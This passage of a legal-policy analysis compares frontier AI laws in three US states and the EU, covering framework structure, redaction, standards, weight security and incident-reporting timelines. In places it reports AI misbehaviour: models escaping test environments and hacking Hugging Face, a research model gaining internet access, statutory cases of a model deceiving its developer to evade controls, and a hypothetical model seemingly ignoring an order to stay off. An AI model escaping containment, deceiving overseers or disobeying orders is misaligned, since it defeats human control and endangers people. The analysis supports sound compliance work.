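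A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late. The developer must still send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the risk landscape. The Code's transparency chapter offers all providers of general-purpose models a standard documentation form, which the European Commission presents as a way to record the information the Act requires.

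The summaries of risk from internal use have no close EU equivalent, because they cover models that the public may never see. In California, a large developer can replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by telling the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York and Illinois, the state agency has to agree to the change. A developer that wants to file every six months should therefore agree on the schedule with those two agencies first, then notify California.

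The statutes provide a confidential channel for these summaries, and all three states exempt them from their public records laws. Gluck's chart, however, treats them as part of the published transparency report. New York's office may share summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general, so Alder should assume that officials may eventually compare its three filings.

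### What a developer can leave out

The states let a developer redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Complying with EU law is not one of the grounds, so if Alder wanted to withhold something because of a European confidentiality rule, it would have to rely on one of the others.

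In the EU, the AI Office receives the framework unredacted and the Model Report with only the redactions that national security laws require. The public receives a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary, along with anything whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards. The Code does not require the developer to describe what it removed.

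For example, Alder might test whether its model helps with handling dangerous pathogens. Alder's Model Report would include sample answers from the test. Its public report for the states would omit them on public safety grounds and include a note that Alder had removed answers about pathogens because they could help an attacker. The public version for the EU could omit both the answers and the note, but publishing one version with the note would satisfy both the states and the EU and save work.

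New York may move closer to the EU's approach. Under the amending bill, the Department of Financial Services could require developers to send their frameworks to its new office. Illinois will give its independent auditors access to unredacted versions from 2028. A developer should therefore write the full text first and derive every public version from it.

### Keeping the documents in step

The EU's deadline for the framework can fall long before a launch. A provider that learns on October 1 that its planned model will pass 10^25 operations has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it notifies the Commission on October 15, it must finish its framework by November 12, even if the model comes out the following spring.

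After a model's release, the EU's documents change more often than the states' do. A state transparency report covers a new or substantially modified model, and the developer's framework describes how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial. An EU Model Report may need an update even if the model hasn't changed. An incident involving a similar model can trigger an update, and so can a better evaluation method that casts doubt on the original results.

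This can leave a developer with a public report that is older than its confidential one. Suppose Alder publishes a low estimate of cyber risk in March, and in June it tells the AI Office that a new test has raised the estimate. The state laws do not expressly require a new transparency report. But they prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Alder could violate them if it kept repeating the March estimate. It is sensible to check the public report each time the EU version changes.

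The AI Office gets access to a new version of the framework within five business days of its approval, while the states allow 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. For up to a month, staff could be following rules that the public has not seen. Publishing the new version when notifying the AI Office removes that gap with almost no extra work.

### How a published promise becomes enforceable

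Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety policy faced mainly criticism. The state laws add the risk of a civil penalty. According to Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. California's law doesn't expressly rule them out, though it also leaves civil penalties to the attorney general.

Under these laws, a false statement about risk is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The duty to comply with the framework has no such exception, so a developer that honestly misunderstood its own framework could still be in breach.

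A February 2026 complaint against OpenAI depended on this kind of wording. The company had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. The framework called for extra safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

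OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. It argued that the safeguards applied only if high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over extended periods), and that the model had not shown this autonomy. The company admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies and expert judgement.

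Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode disagreed that the text was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have settled its meaning before the release, and that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on how a court would read one condition. It more clearly made a drafting mistake by explaining that condition in a report on one model instead of in the framework itself, which let critics cite one document against the other. If OpenAI had amended the framework before the release and published its reasons, the dispute would have been about whether the new rule was wise, not whether the company had followed the old one.

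The Midas Project made a second allegation in September 2026, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments for its latest models, though the company had committed to publishing them, including for loss of control. An omission like this is easier to prove than a missing safeguard because anyone can look for the document.

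California has since sued OpenAI, but over a wider set of events. In July, two of the company's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He filed suit in November, and the department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public.

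Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) likewise describes claims about deceptive safety statements and danger to the public. A state can bring claims of deception or public nuisance without relying on SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the Hugging Face incident fell outside that act's disclosure and enforcement rules, so these other claims matter. The New York and Illinois acts also state that their duties add to those under other laws. Complying carefully with a frontier AI law will not protect a company whose safety claims mislead people in some other way.

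Copying the strictest rule into every document is therefore risky. Suppose Alder puts the Code's six-monthly update of the Model Report into a single worldwide framework, then misses an update. It would have to answer to the AI Office, as it would have anyway. But it would also have broken a promise that California, New York and, from 2028, Illinois can each enforce, although none of their laws requires the update.

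The EU's annual assessment adds to the legal exposure because it must record any instances in which the developer did not follow its framework, and why. If the developer uses one framework worldwide, that record also lists possible violations of state law, and a state attorney general could try to subpoena it. Alder can't avoid the assessment if it follows the Code, but it can leave unnecessary promises out of its framework.

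The drawback of this caution is that lawyers will prefer vague promises if every specific one creates liability. New York's requirement of detail and the Code's required contents limit how vague a framework can become, much more than California's SB 53 does by itself. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53 as requiring little more than choosing a safety plan and being honest about it.

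### One text, annexes or separate texts

A single framework for all regimes is the easiest for staff to follow, and it avoids contradictions between documents written for different jurisdictions. It suits a developer that already works to the EU's standard everywhere. But each EU procedure in the framework becomes a commitment under state law, and the developer still has to maintain a second, redacted copy for the public.

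Writing a separate document for each law limits each promise to the law that requires it, but the documents are hard to keep consistent. Four documents can define the same threshold in four different ways. Suppose Alder's EU framework required extra protection for a model with certain hacking skills and its California framework did not. After an attack, a state lawyer would ask why Alder had considered the protection necessary in Europe but not in California, and both documents would be evidence that the company knew of the risk.

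A core text with annexes largely avoids both problems. The core covers the capability thresholds, the tests, the mitigations, the process for deciding on a release, and the people responsible, all of which should be the same everywhere. An annex adds what only one regime requires. Alder would need only one substantial annex, for the EU, containing the forecasts, the justification of acceptable risk, the update schedule, and the treatment of manipulation and fundamental rights. If Alder writes the core in enough detail for New York, it can serve all three states without state annexes.

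The major developers started from single texts. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's comparison listed one framework for each of the five companies:

| Company | Framework | Date of version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 15, 2025 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | May 14, 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 | July 14, 2025 |
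| xAI | Risk Management Framework | August 20, 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | September 22, 2025 |

All five versions came out before Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's also predate the final EU Code of July 2025. The companies wrote them as voluntary policies, so their choice of a single text is weak evidence of which structure works best under several binding laws. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows the danger of using such a policy to comply with a law without rereading every condition as a court might.

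A framework with annexes should state which laws each part is meant to satisfy, and that the EU annex makes no commitments under state law. A court might not accept that statement as final, but including it is better than leaving it out. Definitions should appear only in the core, so that an annex can't change them. The core, the annexes and each model report should have version numbers, so that the developer can later show which promises were in force on the day it released a model.

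## Using technical standards as a common reference

Alder can take some of the procedures in its safety framework from technical standards, which are documents in which experts agree how to do, measure or describe something. If California, New York, Illinois and the EU all relied on the same standard for testing a model's hacking skills, Alder could run one set of tests for all of them, and no legislature would have to amend its law. Whether this would work depends on how much weight each law gives to standards and whether any standard covers catastrophic risk in enough detail.

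### How a law can point to a standard

California's SB 53 gives standards little weight. In the text reproduced by AGORA, a large frontier developer must describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. The act does not define these terms, name any standard or require the developer to adopt any standard or practice. Illinois's SB 315 includes the same requirement, as does New York's RAISE Act, which demands more detail.

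In California, Alder could probably comply with a paragraph explaining that it organises its work around one federal framework and uses its own methods for everything else. In New York, it should also say which parts of the framework it uses and in which processes.

A developer that names a standard in its published framework can take on a duty that the statute does not impose, because the framework binds the developer. If Alder promises in its framework to maintain a security certification and the certification lapses, Alder has violated its framework, even though California never required the certification.

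Some laws protect companies that follow a standard. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025, which is not a frontier AI law, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through internal review and substantially complies with a federal risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

The EU AI Act goes further by giving a provider that follows a harmonised European standard a "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators assume the provider meets the law unless they have evidence that it fell short. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write the standard. Once they have adopted it, the Commission checks it against the Act and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption begins only then, and it covers only the duties that the standard addresses. For example,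 a standard on model evaluation would not help a provider prove that it had reported an incident on time.

No such standard exists for general-purpose models. Until one does, the Act lets providers rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. The Code does not carry the same presumption, but the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to it. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. If the standards bodies do not deliver, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption as a harmonised standard.

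A legislature can also make a standard compulsory, as many US building codes do for electrical wiring, but none of the frontier AI laws does this. A law that cites a specific edition becomes outdated when the standard is revised, while a law that cites the latest edition lets a private body change legal duties without a vote by the legislature. The three states avoid this problem by letting developers choose which standard to use.

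### What the candidate standards cover

| Document | Status | What a developer does under it | Catastrophic risk from frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary; first published January 2023 | Organises its risk work under four functions | In general terms only |
| NIST and CAISSI guidance on misuse and evaluation | Voluntary; published as drafts from 2024 | Plans tests, limits misuse, protects the model from theft | Yes, mainly misuse |
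| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published December 2023; companies can be certified | Runs a management system for AI | Not specifically |
| European harmonised standards | None for general-purpose models | Nothing yet; the main work concerns high-risk systems | No |
| Hiroshima reporting framework (OECD) | Voluntary; in operation since February 2025 | Answers a public questionnaire | Yes, as one topic among several |
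| Frontier Model Forum reports | Voluntary; written by an industry body | Compares its methods with those of other developers | Yes |

The two best-known documents deal with how an organisation manages risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, divides its AI risk management framework into "govern" (assigning responsibility), "map" (identifying who could be harmed), "measure" (testing for those harms) and "manage" (deciding what to do about them). The framework does not set a limit on acceptable risk. A 2024 supplement on generative AI adds more than 200 suggested actions and lists 12 risks, including false information, copyright infringement and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

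ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard from the two main international standards organisations. To follow it, a company sets an AI policy, assesses risks, and selects controls from an annex, explaining any it leaves out. It then audits itself and corrects any problems it finds. An outside body can certify the company's process, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The certificate shows that a company has a working process for managing AI, but not that a particular model cannot help someone build a weapon, because the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

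NIST's guidance on misuse is closer to the subject of the state laws. The second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from January 2025, covers a model's whole life cycle. It recommends that developers predict how people could misuse a planned model, decide in advance how much risk to accept, and check before release that safeguards keep the risk below that level. A separate draft from January 2026 covers automated benchmark tests, including how to choose a benchmark and report the results. Neither draft sets a score that a model must achieve.

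The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published reports on testing for dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds and choosing mitigations. These reports are probably the easiest documents to cite as "industry-consensus best practices" under SB 53, because they describe what leading developers say they do. They also leave a developer a wide choice of methods, since the members' own methods differ.

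Alder could make a similar case for the EU's Code of Practice, which is more precise than anything else on the list. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. But Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which weakens the claim that the Code represents a consensus. The Code is also not an international standard in the usual sense, because no standards body adopted it.

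Under the Hiroshima framework, companies answer questions about how they apply the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed on in 2023. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes the answers. Under the code, developers should consider weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. The OECD does not verify the answers, so a regulator can use them to compare companies but not to confirm that any company is telling the truth.

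In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards for the AI Act. The Commission's original request in 2023 concerned high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The committee decided to write a new quality management standard for the Act instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation meet its own objectives, while the Act protects other people's health, safety and rights. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore does not give a developer the EU's presumption of conformity.

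NIST, ISO and the European bodies all revise their documents, so a developer should record the edition it used. Otherwise an auditor could later compare the developer's work with an edition published after the work was done.

### CAISSI's role and its independence

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI models, is the obvious source of a detailed American standard. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main contact in the government for testing. The centre helps write guidelines and voluntary standards, and evaluates models for national security risks. It focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The state laws also cover the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, which is not among those examples.

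CAISI's main advantage over other standard-setters is its access to models. CSIS reports that CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026 to evaluate their models before release, adding to existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A body that has tested five companies' models with the same methods could describe a good test much more precisely than a committee working from published papers. But the agreements are voluntary, and an evaluation does not certify that a model is safe.

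The centre has changed its name twice. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and kept it within NIST (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and the second name change almost certainly follows from it. The new name was in use by October 12 (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

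The new vocabulary does not change anyone's legal duties. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order defines "super intelligence" by referring to the existing statutory definition of AI, and that agencies do not need to rewrite old contracts or regulations. Developers should still search federal guidance for both terms, since some agencies continued to use "AI" in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

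The centre's independence is a more serious concern. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story from November, reports that the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story's sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics told the AP that the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

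The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers, and would ensure continued US leadership. In October, an unnamed White House official had given a more direct explanation to The Information, a technology news site. According to Reuters, the official said CAISSI's leadership needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Three senior officials were to move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

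The two accounts differ on how formal the arrangement is, but they come from different sources and both describe the White House taking more control. Neither shows that anyone has changed a finding. According to ABC News, the centre has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking in August why its reports on the safety of AI systems had ended. This lack of publications is easier to verify and matters more for the centre's role in setting standards, because states and developers cannot use unpublished guidance.

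CAISI also has few resources, with an annual allocation of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It lost one director within days of hiring him in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director.

The government's other new test has a similar problem. Trump's order of June 2, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), set up the voluntary scheme for access to models before release. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the National Security Agency will use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models under the scheme. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass the test. But Alder could not explain the benchmark in a public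 framework, and California could not check whether Alder had applied it correctly.

### From statute to evidence: securing model weights

Protecting model weights is a good test of how standards work in practice, because security standards are older and more detailed than those for most other areas of AI safety. CSIS found security measures in every text it compared except Anthropic's legislative proposal.

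SB 53 requires Alder's framework to describe its cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording doesn't specify how strong the protection must be. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of Alder's safeguards, and an employee who alters them could insert a hidden weakness.

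Alder can use ISO/IEC 27001, the general international standard for information security, for basic controls on access, encryption and logging. But the standard was not written for model weights, and a company can choose which parts of its business a certificate covers. A certificate for Alder's offices and customer database would not apply to the computing cluster where it trains its models. NIST's draft on misuse is more specific, since it treats model theft as a risk to manage before training begins.

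The EU's Code is the most useful reference on how strong the protection of model weights should be. Its Security Goal covers outside attackers who closely resemble those in the third of five security levels that the research institute RAND proposed in 2024. An appendix lists measures such as keeping a register of every place where the weights are stored.

Alder could turn these references into the following controls and records:

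| Part of the requirement | Control in Alder's framework | Evidence Alder keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of protection | Security must withstand a professional criminal group and a malicious employee | A dated threat assessment and the reasons for any change |
| Transfer by outsiders | Weights stay encrypted on approved machines listed in a register | The register, encryption settings and reports from simulated attacks |
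| Transfer by insiders | Two people must approve any export | Approval records, access logs and monthly reviews of who has access |
| Modification | Alder checks each weight file against a stored digital fingerprint | The fingerprints, results of each check and investigations of mismatches |

A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different code, so an auditor can detect changes by recalculating the hash and comparing it with Alder's record. A statement that Alder "takes security seriously" is much harder to check.

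Different authorities could use the same records to check different things. California's attorney general would ask whether Alder followed its own framework. If the logs show that one person exported weights alone, Alder broke its two-person rule, regardless of which certificates it holds. The EU's AI Office could also ask whether the rule was strong enough to meet the Security Goal.

SB 53 does not say how long Alder must keep these logs. It would be sensible to keep them for five years, the same period as for redacted text, because Alder may need them to show that the redacted passages were true. Alder would publish the control on exports but could withhold the location of its machines to protect its cybersecurity.

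### Can standards align the laws without new legislation?

The case for relying on standards is strongest where the laws already allow for them, and the states' wording covers future standards as well as current ones. The international and European standards bodies have agreements that let them adopt the same text, so a new ISO standard on evaluating frontier models could also become a European one. If the Commission then accepted it, Alder could cite one document as an international standard in the three states and rely on it for a presumption of conformity in the EU. New York's Department of Financial Services could also use its rulemaking power to specify which standards it considers adequate.

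The main weakness of that plan is that standards take too long to write. In 2023 the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025, but the committee missed the deadline. The lack of standards was one of the main reasons the EU gave for postponing its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Frontier developers release several models a year, so if a standard takes three years to write, every new model may already pass the tests it describes. Standards bodies can reduce this problem by using the standard to set how tests are designed and reported, and putting the test questions in a separate document that they update more often.

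Industry influence is harder to avoid, because the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. CSIS found that the industry-led texts in its comparison were the least demanding, though it attributed this to companies' preference for flexibility and not necessarily to a wish to do less on safety. But the states already let each developer write its own framework, so a standard that several competitors negotiated in public would still be an improvement, since no company could weaken it alone.

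National interests could also prevent the texts from converging. NIST says CAISI's tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments and ensuring US "dominance" of international standards. European regulators may be reluctant to give legal effect to a standard drafted with those aims.

The objection that standards are too general applies to NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, because two developers could follow both documents carefully and reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model. The objection is much weaker for weight security, where an auditor can check a register or a log. Standards for test reporting could become equally precise if developers agreed on what to disclose about their methods. There is much less agreement on how likely a catastrophe must be before a developer should withhold a model, and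 a technical committee has no special authority to decide that.

Even a precise standard cannot change what a statute covers. A good ISO test for political manipulation would help Alder in the EU but would not add that risk to California's law. A common form for incident reports would save Alder some writing but would not change any state's deadline.

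## Reporting one incident to several authorities

When something goes wrong with one of Alder's models, the company may have to report it to authorities in three states and the EU, each with its own deadline and form. Alder has to detect the event, classify it under each law, work out when each reporting period began, file the reports, and correct them as it learns more. Classification is the hardest step, because the states' definition of a "critical safety incident" and the EU's definition of a "serious incident" only partly overlap.

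### Which events count

Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, which matches New York's on this point, a critical safety incident occurs when:

- someone gains access to, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury; or
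- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

Only deception can qualify as a reportable incident without injury or damage. The laws set no minimum severity for a bodily injury, so a broken finger could qualify. They also don't define "loss of control", although a developer may have only days to decide whether it has happened.

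Gluck describes California's and New York's definitions as identical. Her chart lists loss of property as a possible result of losing control of a model, but New York's statute does not. A developer that relied on the chart could report events that the statute doesn't cover.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to people's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice also sets a reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights. The Act's definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so a provider could argue that the Act doesn't require it to report them. That argument doesn't help much if the provider relies on the Code to show compliance.

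### From detection to the corrected report

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how one developer handles and reports incidents. It serves as the company's California framework and as the public summary of its EU one. OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then follow an internal response plan to decide whether the event is a safety incident and how severe it is. Response teams contain the problem and look for its cause, and the company checks which laws require a report.

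OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. At a company organised this way, security staff might handle stolen weights while safety staff handle a misbehaving model, so both teams need to involve the same lawyers. The lawyers should start work as soon as staff open a case, because a developer that waits for the investigation to finish could miss a 72-hour deadline.

Staff should also classify events using the statutes' own wording. OpenAI's framework mentions risks of more than 50 fatalities, for example, while the state laws count deaths and serious injuries together.

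| | What must be reported | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality and sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | Discovering the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from the public records law; may go to the legislature, governor, federal government or state agencies |
| New York | Critical safety incident | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from the public records law; may go to other government bodies |
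| Illinois | Critical safety incident | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | Exempt from the public records law; may go to the legislature, governor, federal government or state agencies |
| All three states, in imminent danger | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovering that risk | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police | No special rule for this disclosure |
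| EU Code | Serious incident | Becoming aware of the model's involvement, including a reasonable suspicion that it caused the harm | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The AI Act's confidentiality rules apply; the Commission can share information with national authorities and, under confidentiality agreements, foreign regulators |

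The least clear point is when California's reporting period starts. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the state's law requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, refers to "discovering" an incident and does not specify how certain the developer must be. Route Fifty's reading is plausible, but a developer with strong evidence of an incident should not delay confirming it to gain more time to report.

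New York's 72-hour reporting period can start when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred or when it formally concludes that one has. The belief will usually come first, so the developer should count from then. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. Neither state pauses the 72 hours for weekends, so someone with the authority to file must always be on call.

The 24-hour disclosure goes to the authority appropriate to the danger, which may not be the agency that receives ordinary incident reports. California's 15-day reporting duty is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, and it's unclear whether calling the police would satisfy both. Alder should make the urgent call and still file the ordinary report.

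State reports are short. The official forms must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. An initial report under the EU Code also covers the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement, the developer's response, and what it recommends the authorities do.

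All three states allow, but do not require, a developer to amend its report when it learns more. The EU Code requires an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of its resolution.

### Stolen weights and no injuries

Suppose that Alder follows the EU Code and sells its model in Europe. In March 2027 someone steals a copy of the model's weights.

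| Time | What Alder knows | What Alder does |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 1, 9:00 | An alarm shows a large transfer from a storage machine | Cuts the connection, saves the logs and opens a case |
| Monday, 15:00 (hour 6) | The machine held the weights, and the transfer was large enough to contain them | Records that the EU's five-day clock has started; checks the state definitions |
| Tuesday, 9:00 (hour 24) | Nobody has been hurt, as far as Alder can tell | Tells law enforcement voluntarily; writes down why no state report is due |
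| Thursday, 15:00 (hour 78) | There are still no known injuries | Checks the state definitions again, 72 hours after it first suspected theft |
| Friday, March 5, 12:00 (hour 99) | The thief's identity is unknown | Sends its initial report to the AI Office, a day before the deadline |
| Friday, April 2 | The case is still open | Sends its first four-weekly update |

No state report is due because the theft has not resulted in death or bodily injury, and the model itself did not escape Alder's control or deceive the company.

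The 24-hour rule would not apply even if Alder learned that a terrorist group had the weights. The rule covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk, and under the statutes the theft does not become one until someone is hurt. Alder should call the police anyway, and other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require separate notices.

On Friday, Alder can tell the AI Office that someone transferred data from a machine holding the weights, that the company believes the data included a complete copy, and that it knows of no injuries. It should not guess who was responsible or offer reassurances it cannot support, such as that the thief will be unable to run the model.

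Now suppose the police tell Alder at 10:00 on Monday, March 22, that the thieves used the model to attack a factory, injuring a worker. The theft may now be a critical safety incident in all three states. Alder has until 10:00 on Thursday, March 25, to report to New York and Illinois, and until April 6 to report to California. It can include the injury in the EU update due on April 2.

Alder could argue that the theft did not "result in" the injury, because the attackers could have done the same with another model. Alder is unlikely to have a clear answer to that within 72 hours, so the safer course is to file and say that the connection is uncertain.

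### An injury during internal use

In a second case, Alder uses an unreleased frontier model to operate machines in its California laboratory. Some of the engineers developing the model work in New York, so that state's law covers the model. On Tuesday, June 1, 2027, a technician orders the model to keep a robotic arm switched off, but the arm starts moving and breaks her wrist.

| Time | What Alder knows | What Alder does |
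|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10:00 | The arm has injured a technician | Gets medical help, tries to disconnect the model from all machines and saves the logs |
| Tuesday, 10:30 | The model may still control a second arm | Clears the room and treats the 24-hour clock as running |
| Tuesday, 11:00 (hour 1) | Engineers still can't confirm that the second arm is safe | Tells the local emergency services |
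| Tuesday, 15:00 (hour 5) | The second arm is safe; a log suggests that the model received the order and started the first arm anyway | Records a reasonable belief that it lost control of the model |
| Thursday, 15:00 (hour 53) | The cause is unknown | Agrees on a short factual statement |
| Friday, 9:00 (hour 71) | The cause is still unknown | Files with New York's office, the Illinois agency and the Illinois Attorney General |
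| Friday, June 11 | A network fault had stopped the order from reaching the model | Amends its New York and Illinois reports |
| Wednesday, June 16 | The investigation supports that explanation | Decides whether it has anything to report to California by the 15-day deadline |

The 72 hours probably started at 15:00 on Tuesday, when Alder saw the log. Filing by 10:00 on Friday is safer because a regulator might decide that the company knew enough when the arm moved.

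On Friday morning, Alder can give the date of the incident and say that it was using the model internally, that a machine the model controlled injured one person, and that a log suggests the model ignored an order. It should describe the loss of control as suspected and name the main checks it has not finished. It should not say that the model "chose" to disobey or that the safeguards worked, because it does not yet know whether either is true.

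Careful wording also offers some legal protection. The state laws make an exception for false statements made in good faith, and an honest early account that turns out to be wrong would fit that exception better than a confident account given without evidence.

By June 11, the event looks like an equipment accident. Alder can correct its reports, although the New York and Illinois laws provide no procedure for withdrawing them. It may never have to file in California, because it has not discovered a critical safety incident. If the cause is still uncertain on June 16, Alder should report to California as well.

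Alder would probably not report to the EU, since it has never placed this model on the European market. If it had, it would have 15 days to report the injury, provided a broken wrist counted as serious harm to health, and 10 days if the technician had died. Workplace safety laws could require another notice, perhaps sooner than any of the AI laws.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers the company's safeguards and how it responds to incidents. OpenAI had also published an incident report on the September event, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

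It is not publicly known whether OpenAI reported the event to any authority. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. An outsider could not find out by requesting OpenAI's reports from California, because the state's public records law exempts such reports from disclosure.

Nothing in the general public account points to an injury or catastrophic damage, so deception is the only remaining ground for reporting under California's definition. OpenAI would have had to report the event if the model was above the 10^26 threshold and used deceptive techniques against the company to subvert its controls, in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. A model can get past a restriction without deceiving anyone, so gaining internet access would not by itself make the event reportable. The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit this behaviour,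 so it would not excuse deception during ordinary training.

The EU's rules may not cover a research model. If they did, the AI Office would look for a listed harm or a serious cybersecurity breach, and limited internet access is not necessarily either. On the public facts, OpenAI may have had no duty to report to any government, but the company knows details of the model's behaviour that the public doesn't, and these could change that conclusion.

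California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. The state said the Hugging Face hack in July did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A hack that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage usually falls outside the definition unless the model also deceived its developer. Senator Wiener says Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead.

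### Why one early report to everyone is not enough

A developer could try to avoid these complications by sending the same report to every authority at the earliest deadline. It would miss fewer deadlines, and the public could not obtain the state reports through records requests. This approach would appeal to a small company with few lawyers.
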